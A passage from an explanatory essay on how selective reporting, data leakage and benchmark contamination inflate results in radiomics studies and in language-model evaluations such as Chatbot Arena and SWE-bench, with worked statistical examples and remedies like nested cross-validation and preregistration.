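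These models mostly used different features. Their average agreement with the best model was 0.19, where 1 means that two models selected exactly the same features. Even a single selection method, applied to slightly different subsets of the same patients, reached only 0.58. However, the features were related, with an average correlation of 0.71 between a selected feature and its closest counterpart in the other model. This correlation was 0.92 in the dataset with the most accurate models (best AUC 0.98) and 0.40 in one where the best AUC was 0.64.

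A non-significant difference does not prove that two models are equally good, especially in small samples, and data from patients at another hospital might have shown that one was better. But a researcher who has only the original data cannot tell which is better, and papers commonly draw conclusions from the features in the model that scored best.

Researchers often call the features in their best model candidate biomarkers, meaning measurable properties that indicate something about the body, as blood sugar does for diabetes. They argue that because the model predicts the outcome best, its features must reflect the disease. Suppose Anna's signature, which uses contrast, has an AUC of 0.72, and a rival that uses a measure of fine edges has 0.71. A paper that reports only the first may conclude that high contrast marks an aggressive tumour, and a laboratory may start looking for the reason.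 Someone who sees both can conclude only that something related to contrast and edges is associated with recurrence. The signature may still predict well, but a feature's presence in the best model is weak evidence that it is a biomarker. Demircioğlu adds that this undermines a common argument for radiomics over deep learning, that radiomic features are easier to interpret.

### One negative paper in 149

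Selection continues when researchers decide what to submit and journals decide what to print. Kocak, Bulut and colleagues (2023), in *NEgatiVE results in Radiomics research (NEVER)*, randomly sampled 149 radiomics papers from leading radiology journals. Only one reported a negative result for radiomics. In 66 (44%), the researchers did not compare radiomics with a non-radiomic approach, so they could not have discovered that something simpler worked just as well.

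Even if every signature in the sample contained a real signal, more studies should have failed, because small studies often miss real but modest effects. Either analysts kept trying until something worked, or the failed studies were never published. The count of 149 papers is not enough to tell which happened, and probably both did.

Similarly, Pozzi and colleagues cite a review in which 26 of 27 glioma studies were positive. The meta-analysis *CT and MRI radiomics in cardiovascular risk prediction* covers ten studies. Seven of them included a non-radiomic model, which never beat the models with radiomic features. The reviewers also ran Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report systematically larger effects, and obtained a p-value of 0.017. Unpublished failures would produce this pattern, since small studies with poor results are the easiest to abandon. With only ten studies,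 though, real differences between the small and large studies could also explain it.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

AI developers can also try many variants, and outsiders have counted them on one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. It rates models from visitors' votes, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased variants there under code names and publish the score of only one. In early 2025 they identified ten private variants from Google, 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and none from academic laboratories. The abstract of the paper's conference version adds that the company with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

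Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. As an experiment, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but ordinary noise is enough for a developer to gain by picking the best score. The intervals extended about 21 points to either side, which implies a standard error of about 11. By the table above, the best of two equally good variants would gain 6 points on average, the best of ten 16 and the best of 27 about 21.

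LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That fits the same formula if the standard error is 5, as one would expect with more votes. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures were inconsistent. They gave about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 variants in another. For ten variants to yield 100 points, their measured ratings would need a standard deviation of 65, far more than noise of 5 to 11 points can produce, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

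LMArena argues that finding a better variant is a good use of a benchmark. The intraclass correlation (ICC) gives the share of the winner's lead that is real, meaning only that the site's voters prefer its answers. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and the standard error is 10, the ICC is 225/(225 + 100) = 0.69. The best of ten variants would then score on average 28 points above the typical one, 19 of them real and 9 due to luck. A competitor that submits a single variant gets neither benefit. LMArena replied that every developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle.

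The operators also rely on fresh votes, which arrive after a model's release and carry no selection bias. If 3,000 earlier votes overstate a rating by 11 points and the site pools them with 2,000 fresh ones, about 7 points of the error remain, and the error keeps shrinking as more votes arrive. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, despite an expected gain of 1.5 standard errors from choosing the best one.

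A different problem arises if the ranked model is not the one people can use. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clear that its ranked version of Llama 4 was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena, as the site is now called, requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release (policy updated April 2026). This rule prevents a swap, but readers still do not learn how many other variants the winner beat.

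### Choices in a release table

Developers usually announce a model with a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of rival models. They choose the harness, the number of attempts, the reasoning budget (how much text the model may produce before it answers) and which rivals to include. With three harnesses, two ways of counting attempts, four budgets and three sets of rivals, they could produce 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 different tables for one benchmark.

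These options can change a score by several points or more, as the earlier examples of harnesses and repeated attempts showed. The comparison can also be uneven even if the developer doesn't intend to mislead, because developers know best how to get good results from their own model. An outsider can rerun the test with other settings, but only the developer's unpublished runs would show whether it reported only its most favorable results.

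### LLM hacking

When a study uses a large language model (LLM) to label its data, choosing a different model or prompt can reverse the study's conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in social science, where researchers increasingly have LLMs label texts that human assistants used to label. AI evaluations do the same when they use an LLM judge to mark another model's answers as safe or unsafe.

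The team collected 37 labelling tasks from published studies, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They formed 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran a regression on the human labels and then repeated it with labels from 18 models, each run with at least five prompts. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels did not, showed no significant difference where the human labels did, or reversed the direction of the difference.

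The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and the smallest in about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference, so the smallest models did no better than always answering "no difference" without reading the texts, which would also be wrong 50% of the time. Missed differences were more common than invented ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest, at almost 70%, for results close to the threshold of significance.

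A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing among the tested combinations of model and prompt. At least one combination gave a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference. Where there was a true difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. Baumann and colleagues call this intentional LLM hacking. The tested models included very small ones that a careful researcher would avoid. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in LLM hacking risk, compared with 21% for the task, which is consistent with the small prompt effects on MMLU.

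The models came from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 generations, so current models may make fewer errors. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct. The removed texts were probably the hardest, so leaving them out may have made the models look more reliable than they would be in practice.

Highly accurate labels can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which an annotator reads patients' notes for side effects and the true effect of the drug is 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Another had 93.6% accuracy but mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug, and gave 0.37. A third had 93.8% accuracy but mostly missed them in the comparison group, and gave 1.43. The more accurate annotators gave worse estimates because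 their errors depended on the treatment. A judge that misses one company's characteristic way of giving a harmful answer would distort a safety comparison in the same way.

Published studies leave plenty of room for such choices. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used language models for a total of 50 measurement tasks. Only four papers explained how the researchers turned the model's text into a number or category. In one case, they asked the model repeatedly until it gave a number. For eight tasks, the researchers reported no check of the measurements. This doesn't show that anyone chose a setup for its result, but a reader would have difficulty finding out whether anyone did.

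### Fixing or reporting the paths

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a time-stamped analysis plan before they see the data. It works best when the data do not yet exist. But 95% of the radiomics studies sampled by Kocak and colleagues were retrospective, so the scans and often the outcomes were already in the hospital's files. A plan registered at that stage still limits later changes, but it cannot prove that nobody had already tried the alternatives. Registering the finished signature before testing it on future patients would give stronger protection, but researchers would have to wait for those patients' outcomes.

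Preregistration alone does not stop a journal from rejecting a negative result. In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the outcome. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of Registered Reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. Even without a similar comparison for radiomics, the field could benefit from Registered Reports, since only one of 149 radiomics papers reported a negative result.

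Researchers can also run every reasonable path and report the whole distribution of results, which is called a multiverse or specification-curve analysis. This suits retrospective data, and Namdar and colleagues did something close to it. Their results show that bin width hardly matters and that a perfect AUC is a fluke. *Radiomics in spinal research*, a 2026 review, similarly recommends reporting every model tested. But someone has to decide which paths are reasonable, and adding many poor or favourable ones changes the distribution. Agreement between paths is also weaker evidence than it looks. All 4,608 analyses of the data from Anna's hospital would use the same 150 patients, so if those patients are unusual, every analysis can be wrong.

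Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce errors in studies that use a language model to label data. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but they increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of error was about 20%.

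### Preregistering for the next model

Ordinary preregistration offers little protection when the instrument is a language model, because a researcher can privately try a hundred prompts, keep the one that works and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that the researcher develop the procedure on current models, register it together with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researcher cannot tune the prompt to that model because it does not exist yet when the procedure is registered.

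The team tested the idea on two tasks with a known answer. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so presumably none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had changed the participants' diets, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. The team ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

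The next model blocked 17 of 23 hacks in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which six of the seven hacks that had worked on the latest model failed on the next one. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model. When the team built a real difference into the diary data, testing the next model detected it about as often as retesting the same model.

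The diary result is less impressive than it looks. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in 31% of runs, and in the experiment about a quarter of all valid results reached that threshold. If the results of successive models were unrelated, about three-quarters of the hacks would fail on the next model, which is almost exactly what happened. Many of these hacks were therefore probably luck. The protocol is good at stopping lucky results, but the diary task gives little evidence about whether it would stop a prompt that pushes every model in the same direction. In the review task, only about one result in eight reached the threshold, so 88% of hacks would have failed if the results were unrelated. Only 74% failed, which suggests that some hacks carry over to the next model.

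The protection comes from committing to one combination beforehand. Waiting for a better model would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 combinations. A dishonest researcher could also register many plans and reveal only the one that worked, but Thomas and colleagues note that some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every plan public.

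The proposal does not transfer directly to a benchmark, because a developer that wants to show what its own model can do cannot test the next company's model instead. An evaluator could apply it to the judge by registering the items, the grading instructions and the passing score, then having the next eligible model grade the stored answers. A developer could also register the harness, the number of attempts, the reasoning budget and the comparison models before it finishes training, when it cannot yet know which settings will favour the new model.

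## Test data that reach the model before the test

However many signatures a team tries, testing the chosen one on patients whose data were not used to choose it should reveal whether it did well only by chance. This protection fails if information from those patients reaches the model before the test, which researchers call leakage. In radiomics, leakage usually comes from doing reasonable steps in the wrong order. In language models, leakage is also called contamination and comes from training text that contains the test items.

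### The wrong order and the right order

Suppose 60 of the 150 earlier patients at Anna's hospital had a recurrence. The team has too few patients to spare a large test group, so it uses five-fold cross-validation. It divides the patients into five groups, or folds, of 30, trains a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test. A hurried analyst might proceed like this:

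1. Correct the features of all 150 patients for differences between scanners.
2. Pick the ten features that best match the outcome in all 150 patients.
3. Add copies of patients with a recurrence until both groups have 90.
4. Split the result into five folds.
5. Try many settings on these folds and report the AUC of the best one.

Each model trains on only four folds, so the procedure looks sound. But the test patients have already influenced the scanner correction, the choice of features, the copies and the choice of settings. The right order starts with the split:

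1. Set one fold of 30 patients aside.
2. Split the other 120 into smaller inner folds. For each setting, fit the scanner correction, select features and add copies using only the inner training patients, then test on the inner fold left out.
3. Take the setting with the best inner result and repeat all the steps with it on the 120 patients.
4. Apply the finished correction, features and model, unchanged, to the 30 patients.
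5. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside, and average the five results.

Statisticians call this nested cross-validation. It takes more computing, because the analyst repeats the whole procedure inside every fold.

### Selecting features on all patients

In the earlier example with 1,000 noise features and 50 patients per group, the sum of the ten best features had an AUC of about 0.9. Cross-validation after the selection would give nearly the same AUC, because the analyst had already used the test patients' data to choose the features. If the analyst instead repeats the selection within each training set, the AUC falls to about 0.5, which is the correct value for noise.

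*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) measured this effect in ten public radiomics datasets. Demircioğlu fitted more than 50,000 models, selecting features either before splitting the data or separately within each training set, and compared the best model from each procedure. Selecting features before the split raised the AUC in all ten datasets, by between 0.02 and 0.149, although the difference was not statistically significant in two of them. For two-year survival in one group of lung cancer patients, the AUC rose from a poor 0.62 to a respectable 0.77. In a prostate cancer dataset with 7,105 features and 100 patients, it rose from 0.85 to a perfect 1.0.

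The inflation was generally larger in datasets with more features per patient. The results obtained with the correct order are probably also somewhat too high, because Demircioğlu took the best of many models in both cases.

### Copying patients before the split

When one outcome is rare, a model can score well by nearly always predicting the other. Analysts often counter this by oversampling, which means adding copies of patients with the rare outcome. A widely used method called SMOTE instead creates artificial patients whose features lie between those of two similar real ones.

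Suppose a data set has 10 patients with a rare complication and 90 without, and all their features are random numbers. An analyst copies the 10 patients until each group has 90 rows, then splits the rows into five folds. The model predicts that each test patient will have the same outcome as the most similar training patient. A test patient with the complication almost certainly has an identical copy in the training data, so the model gets nearly all of these patients right. For a test patient without the complication, the most similar training patient is one of 10 with it or about 72 without it, so the model is right about 88% of the time. The model seems excellent, but its predictions for new patients would be unrelated to their outcomes.

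Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, found that this practice inflated the AUC by up to 0.34 across 15 datasets. When outcomes were random, models still reached an AUC of up to 0.90. The bias grew with the imbalance between the groups and hardly depended on the number of patients, so a larger study would not have removed it. Discarding patients from the larger group before the split, which creates no copies, changed the AUC by at most 0.042.

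This mistake does not seem to be the norm. Demircioğlu judged that five of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that dealt with unbalanced groups had probably made it. He also discusses an earlier study in which Hinzpeter and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.85 for detecting bone metastases that radiologists could not see on CT scans. They described oversampling before the split. He estimates that the true AUC could be 0.65 to 0.70, but he extrapolated this from his other datasets and did not reanalyse theirs. For thyroid cancer that had spread to the lungs, Liu and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. The gap of 0.14 is a rough estimate of how much the leak raised the AUC.

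### Fitting the scanner correction on everyone

Leakage through ComBat, the scanner correction described earlier, can be small. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* used brain scans of 1,740 people from 36 datasets to predict age from the thickness of the brain's outer layer. The average error was 7.35 years when the researchers fitted ComBat on everyone and 7.55 when they fitted it on the training group alone. In the children's scans, fitting it on everyone gave a slightly larger error. Leakage has a greater effect when sites are small. In simulations with 36 sites of 25 people, fitting ComBat on everyone gave an apparent error of 7.3 years, but the error on new people was 8.1. With 250 people per site, the two errors were almost equal.

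A worse leak can occur when the outcome differs between hospitals and analysts tell ComBat to preserve the differences linked to it. To correct a patient's feature x, the program calculates

(x − f(y) − a)/b + f(y)

where y is the patient's outcome, f(y) is the feature's expected value for that outcome, and a and b are the scanner's shift and stretch. If b is 1, f(y) cancels out. But suppose b is 2 and f(y) is 4 higher for patients whose cancer returns. Two patients with the same measured value then end up 2 apart after correction, because the program has used their outcomes. For a new patient like Anna, nobody could do this calculation, since her outcome is what the model is supposed to predict.

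Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, tested this by predicting age from four sets of brain scans, each covering a different age range. The average error was 6.2 years without correction. Correcting all the scans before the split, with age preserved, reduced it to 3.8 years. When they fitted the correction on the training group without preserving age, it removed the age signal along with the scanner differences, and the error rose to 15.9 years.

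Nieto and colleagues also devised a method that avoids the leak. It corrects each test scan several times, assuming a different age each time, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. Its error was 4.1 years, close to the result with the leak. In this experiment, however, recognising which dataset a scan came from narrows down the person's age, so the improvement might not carry over to a hospital with patients of all ages. When they used datasets with the same age range, every method had an error between 6.0 and 6.3 years, and correction made hardly any difference.

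### Tuning settings on the test folds

An analyst who does everything else correctly can still choose the settings that score best on the test folds and report that same score. This is the problem of picking the best of many analyses, but it is hard to notice because the procedure looks like validation. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, split each of 32 datasets in half, estimated the AUC on one half in several ways, and checked the resulting model on the other half.

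| Method | Estimated AUC | AUC on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation, best setting reported | 0.754 | 0.662 |
| The same, but with 30% of patients kept for a final test | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| Nested cross-validation | 0.662 | 0.662 |

Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUC by 0.06 to 0.13 on average, depending on the variant. Repeating it with five different splits reduced the bias but did not remove it. Holding out patients for a final test gave estimates that were nearly unbiased but varied more from split to split.

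The same shortcut did almost no harm on 110 standard machine-learning datasets, most of which have far more cases than measurements. Earlier researchers had used such datasets to argue that nested cross-validation was not worth the trouble. Radiomics studies have few patients and weak signals, so chance has more influence on which setting scores best.

### Leakage in other fields

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 reviews of errors in machine-learning studies, covering 17 fields and 329 affected papers. Pozzi and colleagues give the survey's count as 294. The radiology review found problems in all 62 papers it examined. These totals do not show how common leakage is across science, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors, and some of the reviews examined only a few papers.

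Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars, where several papers claimed that complex models far outperformed the much older logistic regression. All of those claims failed because of leakage, and when they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better. Readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone.

### What happened on outside data

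External validation can expose leakage even if no one finds the error that caused it, because the second hospital's patients were not used in any step of developing the model. But about four in five of the sampled radiomics papers had no external validation.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng, in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 deep learning algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Performance fell for 70 of them (81%). By chance alone, about half would have improved. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly a quarter of the 86 lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

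Suleman and colleagues' own review found a median loss of only about 0.03, but six studies met their criteria. One tested a program that detects broken neck bones. In older patients, the program still found about 85% of fractures, but the share of patients without fractures that it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%.

Leakage is only one possible reason for such losses. The new hospital may have different scanners or patients, and the original result may have been due to chance. To separate these causes, researchers would have to rerun the original analysis in the right order. If the AUC drops on the original patients too, the original method inflated the result.

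### Predicting MGMT methylation from MRI

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour, often treated with the drug temozolomide, which damages the DNA of cancer cells. A gene called MGMT helps the cells repair that damage. In some tumours, a chemical change called methylation switches the gene off, and the drug then works better. Testing for methylation requires tumour tissue, so for more than a decade researchers have tried to predict it from MRI.

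Early results looked promising. *Validation of MRI-Based Models to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation in Gliomas* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists seven studies with 59 to 262 patients and accuracies from 62% to 94.7%. But the validation groups had only 20 to 82 patients, and most studies did not use data from another hospital.

In 2021, radiology and imaging societies organised a public competition in the BraTS series. Competitors received scans and methylation results for 585 patients, and the organisers kept the test patients' results secret. The winner's AUC on the test patients was 0.62. Most of the leaks described above were impossible, because competitors could not select features or tune settings on outcomes they did not have.

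Kim and colleagues then tested the winning model on 400 patients from a hospital in Seoul. Its AUC was 0.562, and the runner-up's was 0.512. By the formula for noise features, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.029 in a group of this size, so the winner was about two standard errors above guessing. There may be a signal, but it is far too weak to guide treatment. The team also trained 420 models of its own, varying the network, the types of MRI image and the hospitals used for training. The accuracy of 337 (80%) did not differ significantly from chance.

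Later work has not improved much on this. *Unimodal vs. multimodal deep learning for non-invasive MGMT promoter methylation prediction* (Oulia, Charton and colleagues, 2026) tried 1,380 configurations on the competition's public data. The best had an AUC of 0.64 in cross-validation but 0.55 on patients the team had set aside. The cross-validation result alone would have seemed to match the best published models on this dataset, which have stayed around 0.62 to 0.65.

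Researchers still disagree about what this means. Robinet, Siegfried and colleagues (2023), in *MRI-Based Deep Learning Tools for MGMT Promoter Methylation Detection*, concluded that the existing tools were unsuitable for clinical use. *Radiomics and Deep Learning Interplay for Predicting MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma* still describes a literature in which some studies find little or no link and others report high accuracy. Oulia and colleagues note that smaller but more uniform datasets have produced AUCs of up to 0.81, and they suspect that the competition's mixture of scanners and hospitals hides the signal. But small datasets are also more likely to produce inflated results. A fair test would apply a finished model from one of the uniform datasets to new patients scanned in the same way. Until a model passes such a test, the results on hidden and outside data deserve more weight than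 the early accuracies. It is not known how much of the early success came from leakage and how much from small samples or selective reporting.

### Benchmark answers in the training text

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which also contains many public benchmarks and their answers. If a model can solve a share p of the items by itself and has memorised the answers to a random share c, its expected score is

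p + c(1 − p)

A model that can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a random 20% will score about 68%. A radiomics analyst can correct a leak by rerunning the steps in the right order, but an outside evaluator of a language model usually can't, because retraining the model without the benchmark is too expensive and developers rarely disclose the training text.

SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to leakage because its tasks come from public projects whose later versions contain the repairs. OpenAI introduced this version of SWE-bench in August 2024, after people had filtered out faulty tasks. On 23 February 2026 it published "Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities" and advised against using the benchmark for the strongest models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) summarises OpenAI's reasons as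 leakage and two kinds of faulty test. Some tests rejected correct repairs that did not use a particular name or detail from the original solution, and others checked for behaviour that was not in the task description.

Faulty tests lower scores and memorisation raises them, so the two errors can partly cancel. Faulty tests can also give memorisation an advantage. If a test accepts only a function name that the task never gives, a model is unlikely to pass unless it guesses the name or has seen the original fix. As scores on such a benchmark approach the maximum, further gains depend increasingly on memorisation.

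OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after its own audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the tests for all the broken tasks rejected correct repairs, a model that had not memorised answers could have scored only about 70%, and 80.3% would be strong evidence of contamination. But some of the broken tests may have been too lenient. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether contamination or lenient tests explain the high scores.

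Developers know about this problem, and two have reported scores while disclosing signs of it. In April 2026 OpenAI published GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic disclosed with Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some test problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

### Testing with new items

The most direct check for contamination is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model's score falls. The new items may be harder, so evaluators need a comparison, such as human test-takers or a model whose training ended before the old items appeared. If the comparison group does equally well on both sets and the tested model does worse on the new one, contamination is a likely cause. The check also needs many items, because for a model that scores about 80%, the difference in score between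 two sets of 1,000 items has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, and checked that people found both sets about equally difficult. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of a drop. Contamination can therefore inflate a score without being the main reason for it.

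Each year's new competition problems serve the same purpose, but there are so few that the results are uncertain, as they were when Hochlehnert and colleagues compared AIME 2024 with AIME 2025.

Another check takes away information a model should need. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models a bug report without the project's files and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench projects and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. This suggests memorisation, although the models may have learned how well-known projects are organised without memorising the particular repairs. Ganhotra cites a study of older programming benchmarks in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan found that models did much better on problems resembling their training text, but problems that appear often on the web may also be easier.

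Keeping test items private prevents contamination from the web, but it makes the benchmark harder to check. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming benchmark, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor. Ganhotra objects that the company published neither the tasks nor how it had vetted them. Unsolved research problems avoid this conflict because the questions can be public and no answers exist to leak.

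### Reused test sets and Hardt's argument

Repeated use can also make a test set's scores unreliable, even if no model trains on it. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 random answer sheets and sees each score. The best sheet will have about 55% right. The person can do better by reversing the answers on every sheet that scored below 50% and then answering each item by majority vote. The sheets now average about 51.3% right, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 79%. The person would still score only about 50% on new items.

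In practice, reuse has done much less harm than this. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image-recognition models for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test photographs using the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The later and more accurate models lost slightly less than the others. If reuse had caused the fall, they would be expected to have lost the most, since their designers had received the most feedback from the old test. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

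In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues also studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors repeatedly see their scores on one part of the test data, while their scores on a hidden part decide the final result. The two sets of scores mostly agreed.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who took part in the Kaggle study, has tried to explain why benchmarks work better than theory would suggest. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Part of his explanation is that researchers mostly respond to whether a new model beats the current best. Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that a leaderboard stays accurate through a very large number of submissions if it reveals a new score only when a model clearly improves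 on the record. This gives researchers too little information to carry out the majority-vote trick. The other part is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even if its absolute scores are wrong, for example when new photographs are harder for every model but the best one still comes first.

This argument does not apply to models trained on the web, which may have seen the answers themselves. A score on 1,000 yes-or-no items reveals at most 10 bits of information, while the answer key contains 1,000. Contamination also differs from model to model. A model that can solve 60% of the items by itself and has memorised a random 20% of the answers scores 68%, ahead of a better model that can solve 65% and has memorised none.

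Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed a partial remedy in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They gave all the models they compared the same extra training on the type of task in the benchmark. Newer models had scored better than older ones trained with similar computing power, but most of this advantage disappeared after the extra training. The method makes comparisons fairer when models have had different amounts of training on a type of question. It does not erase memorised answers, and outsiders can use it only on models they can train.

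A reliable ranking is also not enough for every purpose. On the Seoul patients, the winning MGMT model still ranked above the runner-up, but neither was useful to a doctor. Similarly, a developer who claims that a model fails on fewer than one in a thousand harmful requests needs an accurate failure rate, and ranking above other models does not provide one.

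## Results that replicate while measuring something else

External validation catches leakage and most lucky results, but a signature can pass it at several hospitals and still measure something other than what its developers think. The clearest example is the best-known signature in radiomics, which researchers took for more than four years as evidence that tumour texture predicts survival. Most of its predictive power came from the tumour's size.

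### The Aerts signature

In 2014, Hugo Aerts and colleagues published a signature that predicted cancer patients' survival from CT scans. *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics* (Putz and Fietkau, 2021) describes how it was built. Aerts's team began with 440 features from the usual four families (intensity, shape, texture and filtered images). They looked for features that changed little between repeat scans or between outlines by different doctors, and that also predicted survival. They kept one from each family: energy, compactness, grey level nonuniformity, and the same nonuniformity measure computed on a filtered copy of the image. Then they fitted the weights on 422 lung cancer patients using Cox regression, a standard model for survival data.

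The finished signature had a C-index of 0.65 in lung cancer patients from another hospital and 0.69 in two groups of head and neck cancer patients. Other studies later confirmed it in three more datasets, one of them with 293 German patients. This was unusually good work by the standards of the earlier sections, because the team had tested stability, used only four features for 422 patients, and validated the signature at several hospitals and in a second type of cancer. Researchers saw its success across different scanners as a sign that radiomics could work in practice.

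### Shuffled voxels and tumour volume

Welch, McIntosh and colleagues, including Aerts, re-examined the signature in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019). They refitted it on the 422 lung cancer patients and tested it on 527 patients with head and neck cancer, where its C-index was 0.64. They then repeated the analysis after randomly shuffling the images' voxel values. The outlines stayed in place, so every tumour kept its size and shape but lost its texture. In the earlier example, a shuffle could turn the strip 1, 1, 4, 4 into 1, 4, 1, 4, changing its contrast but not its length.

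After the shuffle, the signature's C-index was again 0.64 for head and neck cancer, and it was 0.60 for lung cancer. Tumour volume alone also reached 0.64. If the signature had depended on texture, the shuffle should have ruined its performance.

Two predictors can have equal scores without using the same information. For example, two unrelated predictors could each have an AUC of 0.64, and combining them would typically raise the AUC to about 0.69. But Welch and colleagues also found that three of the signature's four features closely followed tumour volume. Putz and Fietkau give the rank correlations, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.99 and were at least 0.97 for both versions of grey level nonuniformity. The signature therefore predicted survival mainly because patients with larger tumours tend to die sooner, which doctors already knew.

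### Why the features grow with volume

Energy is the sum of the squared values of all voxels in the tumour:

energy = Σ x² = n × (average of x²)

where n is the number of voxels. If Anna's tumour of 30 cubic centimetres consists of voxels of one cubic millimetre, n is 30,000. A tumour of the same tissue but twice the size has twice the energy. Energy also halves if the scanner uses voxels twice as large, although the tumour is the same.

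Grey level nonuniformity sounds like a pure texture measure, but it also grows with size. The program looks along straight lines through the tumour and counts runs, which are stretches of neighbouring voxels with the same grey level. If there are rᵢ runs at grey level i and R runs in total, the feature is

Σ rᵢ² / R

The strip 1, 1, 4, 4 has one run at each of its two grey levels, so the value is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Repeating the pattern to double the strip's length gives two runs at each level and a value of (4 + 4)/4 = 2, even though the texture is the same.

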